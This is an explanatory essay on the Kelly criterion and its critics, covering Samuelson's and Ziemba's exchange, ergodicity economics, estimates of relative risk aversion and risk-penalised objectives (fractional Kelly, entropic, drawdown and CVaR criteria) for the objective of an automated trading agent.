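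Samuelson illustrated this in letters to Ziemba with investors named Tom, Dick and Harriet. A stock turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal probability, and cash pays nothing. Dick has logarithmic utility and puts half his wealth in the stock. Harriet has γ = 2 and puts in two ninths, which is worth as much to her as a sure gain of 11% a round. She values Dick's stake no more than holding cash, because it turns each dollar into $2.50 or 62.5 cents, and the certainty equivalent of that gamble at γ = 2 is exactly $1. For her, betting Dick's way instead of her own is equivalent to losing 10% of her wealth over one round and 65% over ten. Playing more rounds never removes this loss, even though the chance that Dick finishes richer than Harriet approaches one.

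Tom has γ = 0.5 and puts everything in the stock, twice Dick's stake. For him too, by his own utility function, copying Dick would be as bad as losing 10% of his wealth each round. Ziemba calls Tom's bet over-betting and expects him to go bankrupt. But Tom's growth rate is zero, and Thorp showed that in that case wealth swings without limit in both directions. Under Samuelson's theory, Tom's bet is right for him because it suits his tastes. Most people who use Kelly betting treat the Kelly stake as a ceiling for everyone.

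### An investor who should refuse at every horizon

The example asset has a 6% expected return above cash and 20% volatility, so full Kelly means an exposure of 1.5. An investor with γ = 3 values any exposure L at a sure rate of Lm − γL²σ²/2 a year, which for L = 1.5 is 9% − 13.5% = −4.5%. His preferred exposure is 0.5, which he values at 3% − 1.5% = 1.5%. These yearly rates don't depend on the horizon, so if he refuses the Kelly bet for one year, he also refuses it for a hundred. In the table, he starts with $100.

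| Years | Chance that Kelly is ahead of exposure 0.5 | Median wealth, Kelly | Median wealth, exposure 0.5 | Worth to him, Kelly | Worth to him, exposure 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | $105 | $103 | $96 | $102 |
| 10 | 62% | $157 | $128 | $64 | $116 |
| 30 | 71% | $386 | $212 | $26 | $157 |
| 100 | 84% | $9,002 | $1,218 | $1.11 | $448 |

After a century the Kelly bettor is probably ahead of the γ = 3 investor, with a median wealth seven times as large. The γ = 3 investor would still trade the Kelly bettor's prospects for $1.11 in cash. At 1,000 years the Kelly bettor has a 99.9% chance of being ahead, but his prospects are worth a tiny fraction of a cent to the γ = 3 investor.

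His valuation follows from his utility function, though it looks perverse. With γ = 3, maximising expected utility means minimising the average of 1/W², where W is final wealth. Under the Kelly bet, the worst outcomes push that average up by 9% a year. After thirty years, half of it comes from outcomes in which less than $2 of the $100 is left, which happen about once in 2,000 times. If an investor hears this and says he can live with a one-in-2,000 risk, that suggests his γ is below 3, not that a γ of 3 becomes irrational over long horizons.

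Samuelson also objected to ranking strategies by which one is more likely to finish ahead. Such a ranking can be circular, as Thorp shows with three dice. Die A has a 3 on every face, die B has four 4s and two 1s, and die C has two 5s and four 2s. B beats A with probability 2/3, C beats B with probability 5/9, and A beats C with probability 2/3.

Thorp replies that strategies can't form a cycle in which each is "almost certainly ahead" of the next, and that they hardly can when each is only nearly certain to be ahead. If A beats B with probability 1 − a, and B beats C with probability 1 − b, then A beats C with probability at least 1 − (a + b). This bound is correct but weak over the horizons people have. For an asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, full Kelly has a 66% chance of leading half Kelly after thirty years. If A beats B and B beats C with that probability, the bound guarantees only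 a 32% chance that A beats C.

### What Ziemba concedes

Ziemba wrote his reply partly because Fidelity Investments, a Boston firm under Samuelson's influence, asked him in 2011 to explain the objections. He grants nearly all of them. He finds it uncontroversial that the Kelly rule maximises no utility function but the logarithm, since one utility function cannot substitute for another. He agrees completely with Samuelson that a Kelly bettor can lose heavily over any horizon, however good the bets, and offers as proof his own simulation in which a player lost 98% of his money over 700 favourable bets. He answers the charge that Kelly bettors claim always to finish richer than everyone else by saying that nobody could claim this.

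Merton and Samuelson also object that the limit of expected utility, as the horizon goes to infinity, is not the expected utility of anything, so an argument based on the limit departs from expected utility theory. Ziemba answers with the work of David Luenberger, who in 1993 defined preferences directly over infinite sequences of wealth. Luenberger's investors don't care about changes to any finite number of entries in the sequence. They rank portfolios by the expected log-return, or by the mean and variance of the log-return. Ziemba accepts that this has little to do with betting over a long but finite time. Because these investors are indifferent to everything that happens in their own lifetimes, they are an odd model for the owner of a trading agent.

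Markowitz traced the disagreement to whether the investor's utility depends on dollars or on growth rate. If his utility for dollars stays the same as the game gets longer, the log rule never approaches the best strategy. If his utility depends on the growth rate he achieves, the log rule becomes optimal in the limit, because the achieved rate settles down to its expected value. On the example asset at full Kelly, the standard deviation of the average yearly growth rate is 30% after one year and 3% after a hundred. A shortfall of three points a year may sound tolerable, but over a century it leaves the investor with a twentieth of the money he would have had at the expected rate. Most people haven't decided whether they care about annual rates or dollars on a given date, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same prospects.

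Ziemba defends the Kelly rule on practical grounds. He writes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct and teach users caution, but don't take away from the rule's applications. He also traded cautiously himself. In the 1980s he and a colleague bet that small companies' shares would outperform large ones around the turn of the year. For the edge they estimated, full Kelly betting would have put almost 75% of their wealth at stake. They staked a quarter of the Kelly bet, and in later years he staked about 15% of it, because of trading costs, margin requirements and uncertainty more than personal taste.

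Ziemba also argues that George Soros and Warren Buffett bet as if they were full-Kelly investors, citing their concentrated portfolios, many losing months and very high growth. This is weak support, because the evidence is circumstantial, as Ziemba says, and a list of famous investors leaves out everyone who bet as heavily and lost.

### Should growth over time replace expected utility?

In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters rejects the expected-utility framework that Samuelson and Ziemba share. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over a long stretch of time. Compounding wealth isn't ergodic. In the game that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, average wealth grows while nearly every player loses money. An investor lives through only one history and can't collect the average across all of them, so Peters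 says he should maximise the growth of his wealth along that history. Peters and his collaborators call this programme ergodicity economics.

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, work out when maximising long-run growth agrees with maximising expected utility. They look for a function of wealth, v(W), whose changes have the same distribution in every period however rich the investor is. These changes average out over time to their expected value, so an investor who maximises the long-run growth of v behaves exactly like one who maximises expected utility with v as the utility function. If b(W) is the size of the random swings in dollars at wealth W, the slope of v must be proportional to 1/b(W). When the swings have a constant dollar size, v is a straight line and the growth maximiser is indifferent to risk. When they are proportional to wealth,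 as in ordinary investing, v is the logarithm.

Maximising expected power utility with risk aversion γ is equivalent to maximising growth when the dollar swings in wealth W grow as W^γ. An investor with γ = 3 would be maximising growth only if doubling his wealth made his dollar swings eight times as large. On Peters and Adamou's account, the investor's circumstances determine his risk aversion, and for money that compounds the right value is 1. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters acknowledges that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. A trading agent would place the same bets under either theory, but the theories differ on whether its owner could reasonably want different ones.

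Peters and Adamou overstate their case when they say that people who maximise expected utility are guaranteed to lose actual utility over time. This is true of a risk-neutral player in the 1.5-or-0.6 game, but not of the γ = 3 investor with an exposure of 0.5. His wealth grows at 2.5% a year, so his utility rises in the long run with probability one. On an asset like this one, every investor with a constant γ above 0.5 chooses an exposure with positive growth.

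*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that Peters has misread the theory he wants to replace. Expected utility ranks probability distributions for a single choice made once by one person. It doesn't require anyone to experience the average, and people routinely weigh outcomes that never happen without believing in parallel universes. The theory assumes nothing about how wealth changes over time, so it can't be assuming ergodicity, whereas Peters's own theory does need that assumption.

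In their counterexample, someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10 to the power −200,000. The probability that B leaves $10 million is more than 99.9%, but A has the higher growth rate, so someone following the growth criterion would choose A.

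The example applies more widely than Doctor and colleagues intended. An expected-utility maximiser with a constant γ of 1 or more would also choose A, because he too treats a fall to almost nothing as boundlessly bad. If a round could never leave the player with less than a cent, B would grow much faster and the difficulty would disappear. The example shows that neither the log objective nor a more cautious power utility is reliable for losses near 100%. Doctor and colleagues also point out that people spend money before the end. People want to avoid sharp drops in income and to spend more while raising children, and a growth rate doesn't account for those preferences.

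Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, makes a similar point using a person who earns, spends and invests through youth, middle age and retirement. Toda says that any first-year doctoral student in economics could write that problem down, and that ergodicity economics has no answer to it. He calls the programme pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions. The label is harsh, since Toda himself notes that the growth rule makes a sharper prediction than expected utility about the simple choice between a stock and cash. The growth rule predicts that everyone holds exactly the Kelly exposure, while expected utility predicts only that each person's holding is proportional to it.

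Meder and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested another prediction, that people's attitude to risk depends on how their wealth changes. Gambles added or subtracted money in one treatment and multiplied the player's money by a factor in the other. In each treatment, players started with about $150, made 312 choices between even-odds gambles, and received the outcomes of ten of those gambles, drawn at random. They behaved roughly as if they had linear utility when the gambles were additive and logarithmic utility when they were multiplicative, as the growth theory predicts.

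Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the experiment, have a different explanation. Players received only the final sum, so treating each choice as if it stood alone is an error. The consequences of multiplying gambles are also harder to work out, and people tend to avoid gambles they can't assess. Either explanation would account for more caution in the multiplying treatment. It is less clear why confusion would produce a γ of about 1, so the experiment is some evidence for the growth theory. But a game played for a few hundred dollars is weak evidence of how much of their savings people would want an agent to risk.

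### Is Kelly betting only about logarithmic utility?

The same dispute took place in plainer terms in 2021 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, by a contributor called SimonM, argues that people focus too much on utility functions and the formula, and that the rule is valuable because bets are repeated. People have to allow for volatility drag when their bets compound. SimonM accepts that the Kelly bet maximises log utility but finds that description unhelpful. He says he has no real sense of his own utility function, but knows he wants to be able to repeat his bets without risking ruin.

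In the comments, a contributor called abramdemski replies that repetition alone changes nothing. Someone who values every dollar equally should want as much money as possible, on average, after the first bet to prepare for the second, so he should stake everything both times. Over ten flips of the 60% coin, this multiplies his money by 6.2 on average, against 1.5 for the Kelly bettor, but leaves him a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Most people find that insane. abramdemski blames the assumption that every dollar is worth the same, and says that someone who rejects it for repeated bets should also reject it for a single bet. He also objects that Peters is in effect already taking a logarithm by measuring success as the ratio of wealth from one round to the next instead of the difference.

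He then guesses that an investor with diminishing returns to money will act more and more like a log maximiser as the number of bets grows. This is wrong for power utility, as the table for the γ = 3 investor shows. SimonM cites the economist Jan Mossin's 1968 proof that, for a wide class of utility functions, the best plan for many periods is to act in each period as if it were the last.

Repetition does matter for some other utility functions. Suppose a player wants $100, values each dollar up to that equally, and has no use for more. With one flip of the 60% coin left, each dollar he holds below $50 is worth $1.20 to him, because he will stake it. Each dollar above $50 is worth only 80 cents, because it lets him stake less. The coming flip therefore makes him risk-averse about earlier bets. Real investors have similar targets and deadlines, so SimonM's instinct has some basis, but these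 don't lead to logarithmic utility in particular.

Another contributor, johnswentworth, argues from symmetry. If an investor doesn't care what order his bets come in, his preferences over them depend only on a sum with one term for each bet, which makes a sum of log-returns look natural. Adding log-returns is convenient, but the investor still has to choose whether to be risk-neutral about the total. The γ = 3 investor's utility can be written, up to a constant, as −e^(−2x), where x is the sum of his log-returns. He also ignores the order of his bets, but he turns down the Kelly stake.

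abramdemski is right about the logic, and SimonM largely accepts this. He answers that he wasn't trying to prove anything, and that people who don't know their utility functions need rules of thumb. That is reasonable for someone sizing their own bets. But the designer of a trading agent has to write down an objective, and every objective implies some attitude to risk, so it is worth trying to find out the owner's attitude.

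### Finding the investor's γ

One question is enough for a first estimate. Offer the investor an even chance of doubling his wealth or losing some percentage of it, and ask what percentage would leave him indifferent. Write x for that loss as a fraction of wealth. Indifference under power utility means that

½ × 2^(1−γ) + ½ × (1 − x)^(1−γ) = 1,

so x = 1 − (2 − 2^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)). For logarithmic utility the condition is that 2 × (1 − x) = 1, which gives a loss of half.

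| γ | Loss that balances an even chance of doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 10 | 7% |

An owner who would refuse an even chance of doubling his money or losing a third of it has a γ above 2, so an agent with a log-return objective will take more risk than he wants. The stakes in the question have to be large, because answers about small bets can imply implausible values of γ. Someone with $10,000 who turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 has, by the formula, a γ of about 90, and would also refuse an even chance of doubling his money or losing 1% of it. Nobody is that timid, and the usual explanation is that people dislike small losses for reasons unrelated to their total wealth. A second question with a different gain is a useful check. If the gain is 20%, the loss that would make the investor indifferent to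 the bet is 17% at γ = 1, 14% at 2, 12% at 3 and 10% at 5. These losses are close together, so the doubling question distinguishes investors better.

How much risk an investor should want in an account depends on its share of his total wealth. Suppose he has γ = 3 over everything he owns and gives an agent a fifth of it. Doubling the account would add 20% to his total wealth, and he would accept an even chance of that gain against a loss of up to about 12.5% of the total, which is 62% of the account. His γ for the account alone is about 0.6, or 3 times one fifth. A log-return objective has γ = 1, so it would make the agent more cautious than he needs, provided that his other wealth is safe and doesn't fall at the same time as the account. His γ for the account rises as the account becomes a larger share of his wealth.

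Spending commitments, by contrast, call for a higher γ. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility has $100 but must keep $60 for next year's school fees. With only $40 free, he would risk at most about $29 on a coin flip to gain $100. If his agent's inputs include the $100 but not the fees, its γ should be about 2.5. Many of the spending needs that Doctor and colleagues and Toda raise against the growth rule can be roughly included in an agent's objective, as a higher γ or a sum the agent may not touch.

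### What researchers have measured

Economists have tried to measure γ from data on people's behavior. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. All of them rely on an equation that relates households' risk aversion to how their spending moves with the returns on their assets. The estimates vary widely. In the 2022 working-paper version, the median is 3.8, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is 99. The median is 1.3 for studies in economics journals and 17.8 for those in finance journals.

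Part of the reason is that researchers are more likely to publish statistically significant estimates, and an imprecise study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large. To correct for this, Elminejad and colleagues compare estimates with their margins of error, and they conclude that the bias has inflated the average about sevenfold. After correction, the mean is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the correction method. The doubling question supports such a correction. At the uncorrected finance median, people would refuse an even chance of doubling their wealth if it meant risking 5% of it. In the corrected finance range, the most they would risk is between 11% and 33%.

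The values of γ that economists assume in their models are higher than the corrected estimates. Elminejad and colleagues collected 446 assumed values from 200 studies and found a median of 6. The most common value is 10, and many authors justify it by quoting a 1985 article by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott that gave 10 as a reasonable upper limit. A designer who copies γ from a finance model may therefore be using a value with little evidence to support it. For work in finance, Elminejad and colleagues consider power utility with γ = 3 fairly consistent with the evidence.

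They warn against treating the mean of 1 in economics as support for logarithmic utility. Under power utility, a single number sets both how much an investor dislikes risk and how willing they are to move spending from one year to another, and research on spending implies a value of about 3. The warning matters less for an agent that pays nothing out until the end, since it has no spending to move.

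Studies that look only at people who own shares find markedly lower risk aversion, and these people are the most likely to hand money to a trading agent. The estimates are population averages, and individuals vary too widely for an agent's owner to infer a personal γ from them. They do show that an owner who would accept equal chances of doubling or halving his wealth is well within the ordinary range. For that owner, maximising log-return is about the right objective without adjustment.

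## Choosing an objective that penalises risk

An owner with γ = 3 wants a third of the Kelly exposure to the example asset, but an agent with a plain log-return objective would hold three times that much. To shrink the bets, the designer can change the utility function, scale down the Kelly bet, subtract a penalty for variance or for the worst outcomes, or limit drawdowns. In the coin and asset examples, these methods give nearly the same bets once their parameters are matched. They differ more on bets with rare large gains or losses, and the same parameter value can mean different amounts of caution in different formulas.

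### Power utility with γ above 1

A player with relative risk aversion γ who stakes a fraction f of wealth on the 60% coin maximises the average of W^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The slope of this average is zero when

0.6(1 + f)^(−γ) = 0.4(1 − f)^(−γ), or (1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/γ).

With p/q = 1.5, the best stake is 20% at γ = 1, 10.1% at γ = 2, 6.7% at γ = 3 and 4.1% at γ = 5.

For the asset, the investor values an exposure L at a sure rate of Lm − γL²σ²/2. The slope, m − γLσ², reaches zero at

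L = m/(γσ²).

This is Merton's formula, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969. For the example asset it gives exposures of 1.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.3 at γ = 1, 2, 3 and 5. Raising γ from 1 to 3 cuts growth from 4.5% to 2.5% a year and volatility from 30% to 10%. The formula assumes the investor can adjust the position continuously, but the lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* use an approximation to the portfolio's log-return that works well for many return distributions over separate periods.

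Power utility with γ above 1 limits how much utility an investor can gain from more wealth. At γ = 2 utility is −1/W, which rises towards zero as wealth W grows but never reaches it. An investor with W = 1 has a utility of −1. A bet with an even chance of unlimited wealth or of losing half his money also has an expected utility of −1, since half of 0 plus half of −2 is −1. So no prize would persuade him to accept an even chance of losing more than half his money. At γ = 3 the same is true of losses above about 29%.

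The penalty for losses has no limit, so the result can depend heavily on how likely the designer thinks a near-total loss is. Power utility, like a sum of log-returns, depends only on final wealth, so an owner who would withdraw the money after a 30% fall needs to add something to the objective that accounts for such falls.

### Fractional Kelly

Merton's exposure is the Kelly exposure divided by γ. If the asset's log-returns are normally distributed and its expected return and volatility never change, staking a share c = 1/γ of the Kelly bet is exactly optimal for an investor with power utility. Ziemba and MacLean match half Kelly with the utility −1/W and quarter Kelly with −1/W³. They report that John Maynard Keynes, who ran the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, from 1927 to 1945, bet about 80% of Kelly, which corresponds to a γ of 1.25.

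For other bets the rule is approximate, and Ziemba and MacLean note Thorp's finding that the approximation can be very poor. The next table compares half Kelly with the best stake for an investor with γ = 2.

| Bet | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Best stake at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of winning at even money | 20% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 99% chance of winning at even money | 98% | 49% | 82% |
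| 95% chance of a 15% gain, 5% chance of a 95% loss | 67% | 33% | 41% |
| 20% chance of winning at 10 to 1 | 12% | 6% | 5.0% |

Half Kelly stakes far too little on the near-certain bet. Full Kelly stays below 100% there only because a single loss at 100% would lose everything, so risk aversion reduces the stake less than it does on the coin. For the γ = 2 investor, the 82% stake is worth a sure gain of 67% a bet, while half Kelly is worth only 46%. On the long shot, half Kelly stakes slightly too much, because this investor puts little value on very large wins.

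Ziemba and MacLean simulated fractional Kelly with shares and cash. Shares returned 10.2% a year on average with a volatility of 20.3%, and cash paid 3.9%, so the Kelly exposure to shares was 1.53 times wealth. In each of 3,000 runs, the investor started with $1,000 (inferred from their averages) and rebalanced once a year for 40 years.

| Share of Kelly bet | Exposure | Ended ahead | Ended above $10,000 | Lowest final wealth |
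|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.4 | 100% | 57% | $2,368 |
| 0.52 | 0.8 | 99.9% | 76% | $701 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 98.5% | 76% | −$4,970 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 92.6% | 70% | −$133,456 |
| 1.57 | 2.4 | 62.5% | 46% | −$102.5 million |

Going from half to three quarters of Kelly didn't raise the chance of a tenfold gain. It also took the exposure above 1, where an investor who trades only once a year can lose more than they have, and the simulation let the resulting debts grow. The footnote that gives the formula for the exposure leaves out the square on σ, which gives 0.31 instead of 1.53.

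Staking a fixed share of today's Kelly bet also leaves out part of the best portfolio when expected returns change over time. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2026) shows that the missing part is a hedge against changes in future opportunities.

### Variance penalties and the entropic criterion

Power utility of final wealth can be rewritten in terms of log-returns, which a learning agent receives step by step. Let x be the cumulative log-return, so that final wealth is W₀e^x. For γ above 1, maximising the average of W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) means minimising the average of e^(−(γ−1)x), and this is the same as maximising

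J = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θx)], with θ = γ − 1,

where E stands for the average over outcomes. J is the investor's certainty equivalent, measured in log-return. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, call a criterion of this form the entropic risk measure. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small θ gives

J ≈ E[x] − (θ/2) Var[x].

So power utility of final wealth is roughly the average total log-return minus (γ − 1)/2 times its variance. The formula is exact if x is normally distributed. For the asset, the average yearly log-return is Lm − L²σ²/2 and its variance is L²σ². The volatility drag and the penalty add up to γL²σ²/2, the deduction in Merton's problem.

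Lleo and Runggaldier maximise J and find that the weight on the Kelly portfolio is 1/(1 + θ), or 1/γ. The agent approaches full Kelly as θ approaches zero, and bets more than Kelly when θ is negative. They also show that a risk-averse agent bets like a Kelly bettor facing an opponent who can shift the probabilities against the bettor, with a penalty that rises with the size of the shift. For the asset at γ = 3, the opponent lowers the expected return from 6% to 2%, and the Kelly exposure at 2% is 0.5, the same as Merton's. An owner who can't quantify his risk aversion may find it easier to estimate how much he doubts the forecast.

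Suppose a designer subtracts λ/2 times the variance from the average return. The resulting risk aversion γ depends on whether the returns are simple or logarithmic. With simple returns, the objective is Lm − λL²σ²/2, so γ = λ. With log-returns, the average already includes a deduction of L²σ²/2, so γ = 1 + λ.

| Coefficient λ | Exposure, penalty on simple returns | Exposure, penalty on log-returns |
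|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A coefficient of 0.5 on log-returns is a sensible choice for an owner with γ = 1.5. The same coefficient on simple returns gives twice the Kelly bet, which has no growth. The two are easy to confuse because published formulas differ in which return they use. Nass and colleagues apply the entropic measure to a portfolio's simple return, so their coefficient is γ, while Lleo and Runggaldier apply the same formula to log-returns, so theirs is γ − 1. *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses γ for a variance penalty on log-returns, added to a utility function with its own risk aversion. A γ of 3 in that paper means a relative risk aversion above 4.

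When a formula uses dollar profits, its risk coefficient has to be multiplied by the investor's wealth to give the equivalent γ. In *Deep Hedging*, Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022) train agents at J.P. Morgan to hedge portfolios of derivatives, and apply the entropic formula to the total cash the agent makes. An investor who applied it this way to the example asset would hold the same dollar amount however rich he became. With a coefficient of 0.03 per dollar, he holds $50 when he has $100, as an investor with γ = 3 would, and still holds $50 when he has $200, which corresponds to γ = 6. That may suit a trading desk with a fixed budget for losses, but it doesn't suit savings that compound.

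Many designers reward an agent for its log-return minus that of a benchmark index, which can undo much of the caution that a higher γ adds. A plain log-return agent bets the same with or without the benchmark, because it can't affect the index's return. With γ = 3, however, the objective penalises differing from the index. Lleo and Runggaldier's formula adds 1 − 1/γ of the benchmark portfolio to the agent's holdings. If the example asset is the index, exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17.

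Another problem with replacing J with its approximation, the average minus a multiple of the variance, is that the variance counts large gains as risk. Suppose an agent is offered a free ticket with a 1% chance of multiplying its wealth by ten. The average log-return is 0.023 and the variance is 0.052, so at θ = 2 the score is 0.023 − 0.052 = −0.029, and the agent turns the ticket down. An investor with power utility and γ = 3 would value the same ticket at 0.5% of their wealth. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) studies the smallest change to mean–variance utility that removes this failure to prefer more money to less.

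The variance also understates the danger of rare crashes. For example, one bet in the fractional Kelly table gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% otherwise. A variance penalty on simple returns with a coefficient of 3 leads to a stake of 55%. An investor with γ = 3 would stake 29%, and would find the 55% stake as bad as a sure loss of 1.5% on every bet.

If the objective penalises the variance of the total return, the agent's plan can change as time passes, even when it learns nothing new. Before two flips of the coin, the agent can reduce the spread of its total by betting less after a win and more after a loss. Once the first flip has landed heads, that result is no longer uncertain, so the agent has no reason to stick to the smaller bet. Cao and colleagues deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a plan that the agent will still want to follow later. *A Dynamic Mean-Variance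 Analysis for Log Returns* does the same for a plain variance penalty and finds a direct link to power utility. The entropic criterion doesn't have this problem. Murray and colleagues note that it is the only utility besides the plain average for which the value of a position today follows from the reward at the next step and the value after it.

Some owners find a growth target easier to state than a γ. *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (2014) proves that, over a long horizon, the strategy least likely to fall short of a target growth rate is approximately optimal for a power utility whose γ is determined by the target. For the example asset and a target of ℓ a year above cash, γ is S/√(2ℓ). A target of 0.5% gives a γ of 3, a target of 2% gives 1.5, and a target of 4.5%, the highest growth rate the asset allows, gives 1.

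### Limiting drawdowns

An owner may care about a specific event, such as a fall that would make him take his money back. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, maximise growth subject to a limit on the probability that wealth ever falls below a given share α of its starting value. An exact limit is hard to compute, so they use a condition that guarantees it. If β is the highest probability the owner will accept, they set λ = ln β / ln α and require that

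the average of (growth factor)^(−λ) is at most 1,

where the growth factor is what one bet multiplies wealth by.

If an owner will accept at most a 10% chance of ever losing 30%, λ = ln 0.1 / ln 0.7 = 6.46. The quantity W^(−6.46), where W is wealth as a multiple of its starting value, starts at 1, and the condition ensures that it never rises on average. If W fell to 0.7, the quantity would reach 0.7^(−6.46) = 10. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The same argument works for every other level, so the chance of ever losing half is at most 0.5^6.46, or 1.1%.

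On the 60% coin the condition is

0.6(1 + f)^(−6.46) + 0.4(1 − f)^(−6.46) ≤ 1,

and the largest stake that satisfies it is 5.4%, about 27% of the Kelly bet. Growth is 0.94% a flip, a little under half the maximum.

For the asset, the condition gives the same answer as Thorp's drawdown formula. The exponent 2/c − 1 must be at least 6.46, so c, the fraction of Kelly, is at most 0.27 and the exposure at most 0.40. The corresponding γ is (λ + 1)/2, or 3.7. Using λ = 6.46 itself as γ would reduce the exposure to 0.23. The formula doesn't include the Sharpe ratio, so a given drawdown limit sets the same fraction of Kelly for a good asset as for a poor one.

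Busseti and colleagues count only falls below the starting sum, which can leave an owner exposed later on. For the coin that wins 99% of the time, with the same limit, the condition allows a stake of 50%. The first bet has only a 1% chance of losing half the money. After two wins, a loss leaves the agent above its starting sum, so the limit does not count it. Over 252 such bets, the agent still has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and each loss halves its wealth. An owner who worries about falls from a peak must either reset the starting sum from time to time or penalise such falls directly.

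Stanislaus Maier-Paape (2016) takes the second course in *Risk averse fractional trading using the current drawdown*. He splits the expected log-return over a series of trades into the part from series that end in profit and the part from series that end in loss. He replaces the losing part with the expected current drawdown, which is the logarithmic fall in wealth from its peak to the end of the series. The expected drawdown is always at least as large as the loss it replaces, so the objective is more cautious than log-return.

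For an asset like the one in the example, the chance that wealth is below a share x of its earlier peak at a randomly chosen late date equals the chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth. A full-Kelly agent therefore has an even chance of holding less than half its earlier peak at such a date, while a half-Kelly agent is typically 21% below its peak. As the series of trades gets longer, the average drawdown settles at a fixed size but the expected total gain keeps growing, so the bet that maximises Maier-Paape's objective moves back towards the Kelly bet. The number of trades in the series therefore affects how much risk the agent takes.

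Busseti and colleagues tested their condition on two simulated problems, each with 19 risky bets and 100 rounds, and counted how often wealth fell by more than 30%. In one problem, some bets had rare extreme payoffs. There, full Kelly grew wealth by 6.2% a round but had a 40% chance of a fall that large. With λ = 6.46, which guaranteed a chance of at most 10%, the chance was 7.3% and growth was 4.3%. Lowering λ to 5.5 raised the chance to 9.9% and growth to 4.7%. At the same 10% risk, fractional Kelly grew wealth by only about 3.5%. It shrinks all the Kelly bets together, so it kept full Kelly's concentration on one bet, while the condition spread the money out. A quadratic approximation close to a variance penalty did nearly as well as the full method, with growth of 4.4%.

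In the other problem, returns came from a mixture of two lognormal distributions without added extreme payoffs, and fractional Kelly did as well as the constrained bets. As in the earlier table, fractional Kelly works well when returns are close to lognormal and less well when they aren't.

### Penalising the worst cases

Banks usually measure risk by the worst outcomes. Value-at-risk at 5% is the loss that the investor exceeds only 5% of the time. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), sometimes called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Value-at-risk can miss a crash entirely. At the 10% level, it shows no risk for the bet with a 5% chance of losing 95%, because more than 90% of outcomes are gains. The CVaR at 10% is 40% of the stake, the average of a 95% loss and a 15% gain.

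CVaR of simple returns can't determine the size of a bet. Doubling the position doubles the CVaR, which Murray and colleagues call somewhat unnatural because they expect risk to grow faster than the position. On one flip of the coin, the average profit is 0.2f and the CVaR at 5% is f, the whole stake. Subtracting w times the CVaR gives f(0.2 − w), so the agent stakes everything if w is below 0.2 and nothing if it is above. The same happens with the asset, whose CVaR over a year is about 35% of the position. The agent borrows as much as it can when w is below 0.17 and holds only cash when w is higher.

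Risk penalties work less well when the investor can trade along the way. *Dynamic growth-optimum portfolio choice under risk control* (Wei and Xu, 2021) describes an earlier result by He and colleagues, who penalised value-at-risk, CVaR and related measures of final wealth in a market with continuous trading. The investor tended to take unlimited leverage, and the level of risk didn't depend on the return he aimed for. He can keep most of his money in cash, so he loses little in the worst cases, and gamble the rest on a position that pays off only in the very best outcomes.

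Wei and Xu apply the same risk measures to log-returns instead. The logarithm gives diminishing value to large gains, so the objective has a sensible maximum, and as the investor becomes more tolerant of risk his portfolio moves smoothly from the least risky one to the Kelly portfolio. For the coin, subtracting w times the CVaR of one flip's log-return gives

0.6 ln(1 + f) + (0.4 + w) ln(1 − f),

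with the best stake at (0.2 − w)/(1 + w). At w = 0.1 this is 9.1%. The agent bets like a Kelly bettor who thinks tails is more likely than it is.

For the asset, suppose the agent holds a fixed exposure and the designer measures the CVaR of its log-return over T years. The best exposure is then

L = m/σ² − (w/(1 + w)) × 2.06/(σ√T),

where 2.06 is the number of standard deviations between the average of a normal distribution and the average of its worst 5%. At w = 0.1, the exposure is 0.56 if the designer measures risk over one year, 1.20 over ten years and 1.33 over thirty. If he measures it daily, the agent holds no shares at all. Average return grows with time, but its spread grows only with the square root of time, so a CVaR penalty bites hardest over short periods. The weight w therefore means nothing until the designer has stated the period. Variance grows in proportion to time, so variance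 penalties don't have this problem.

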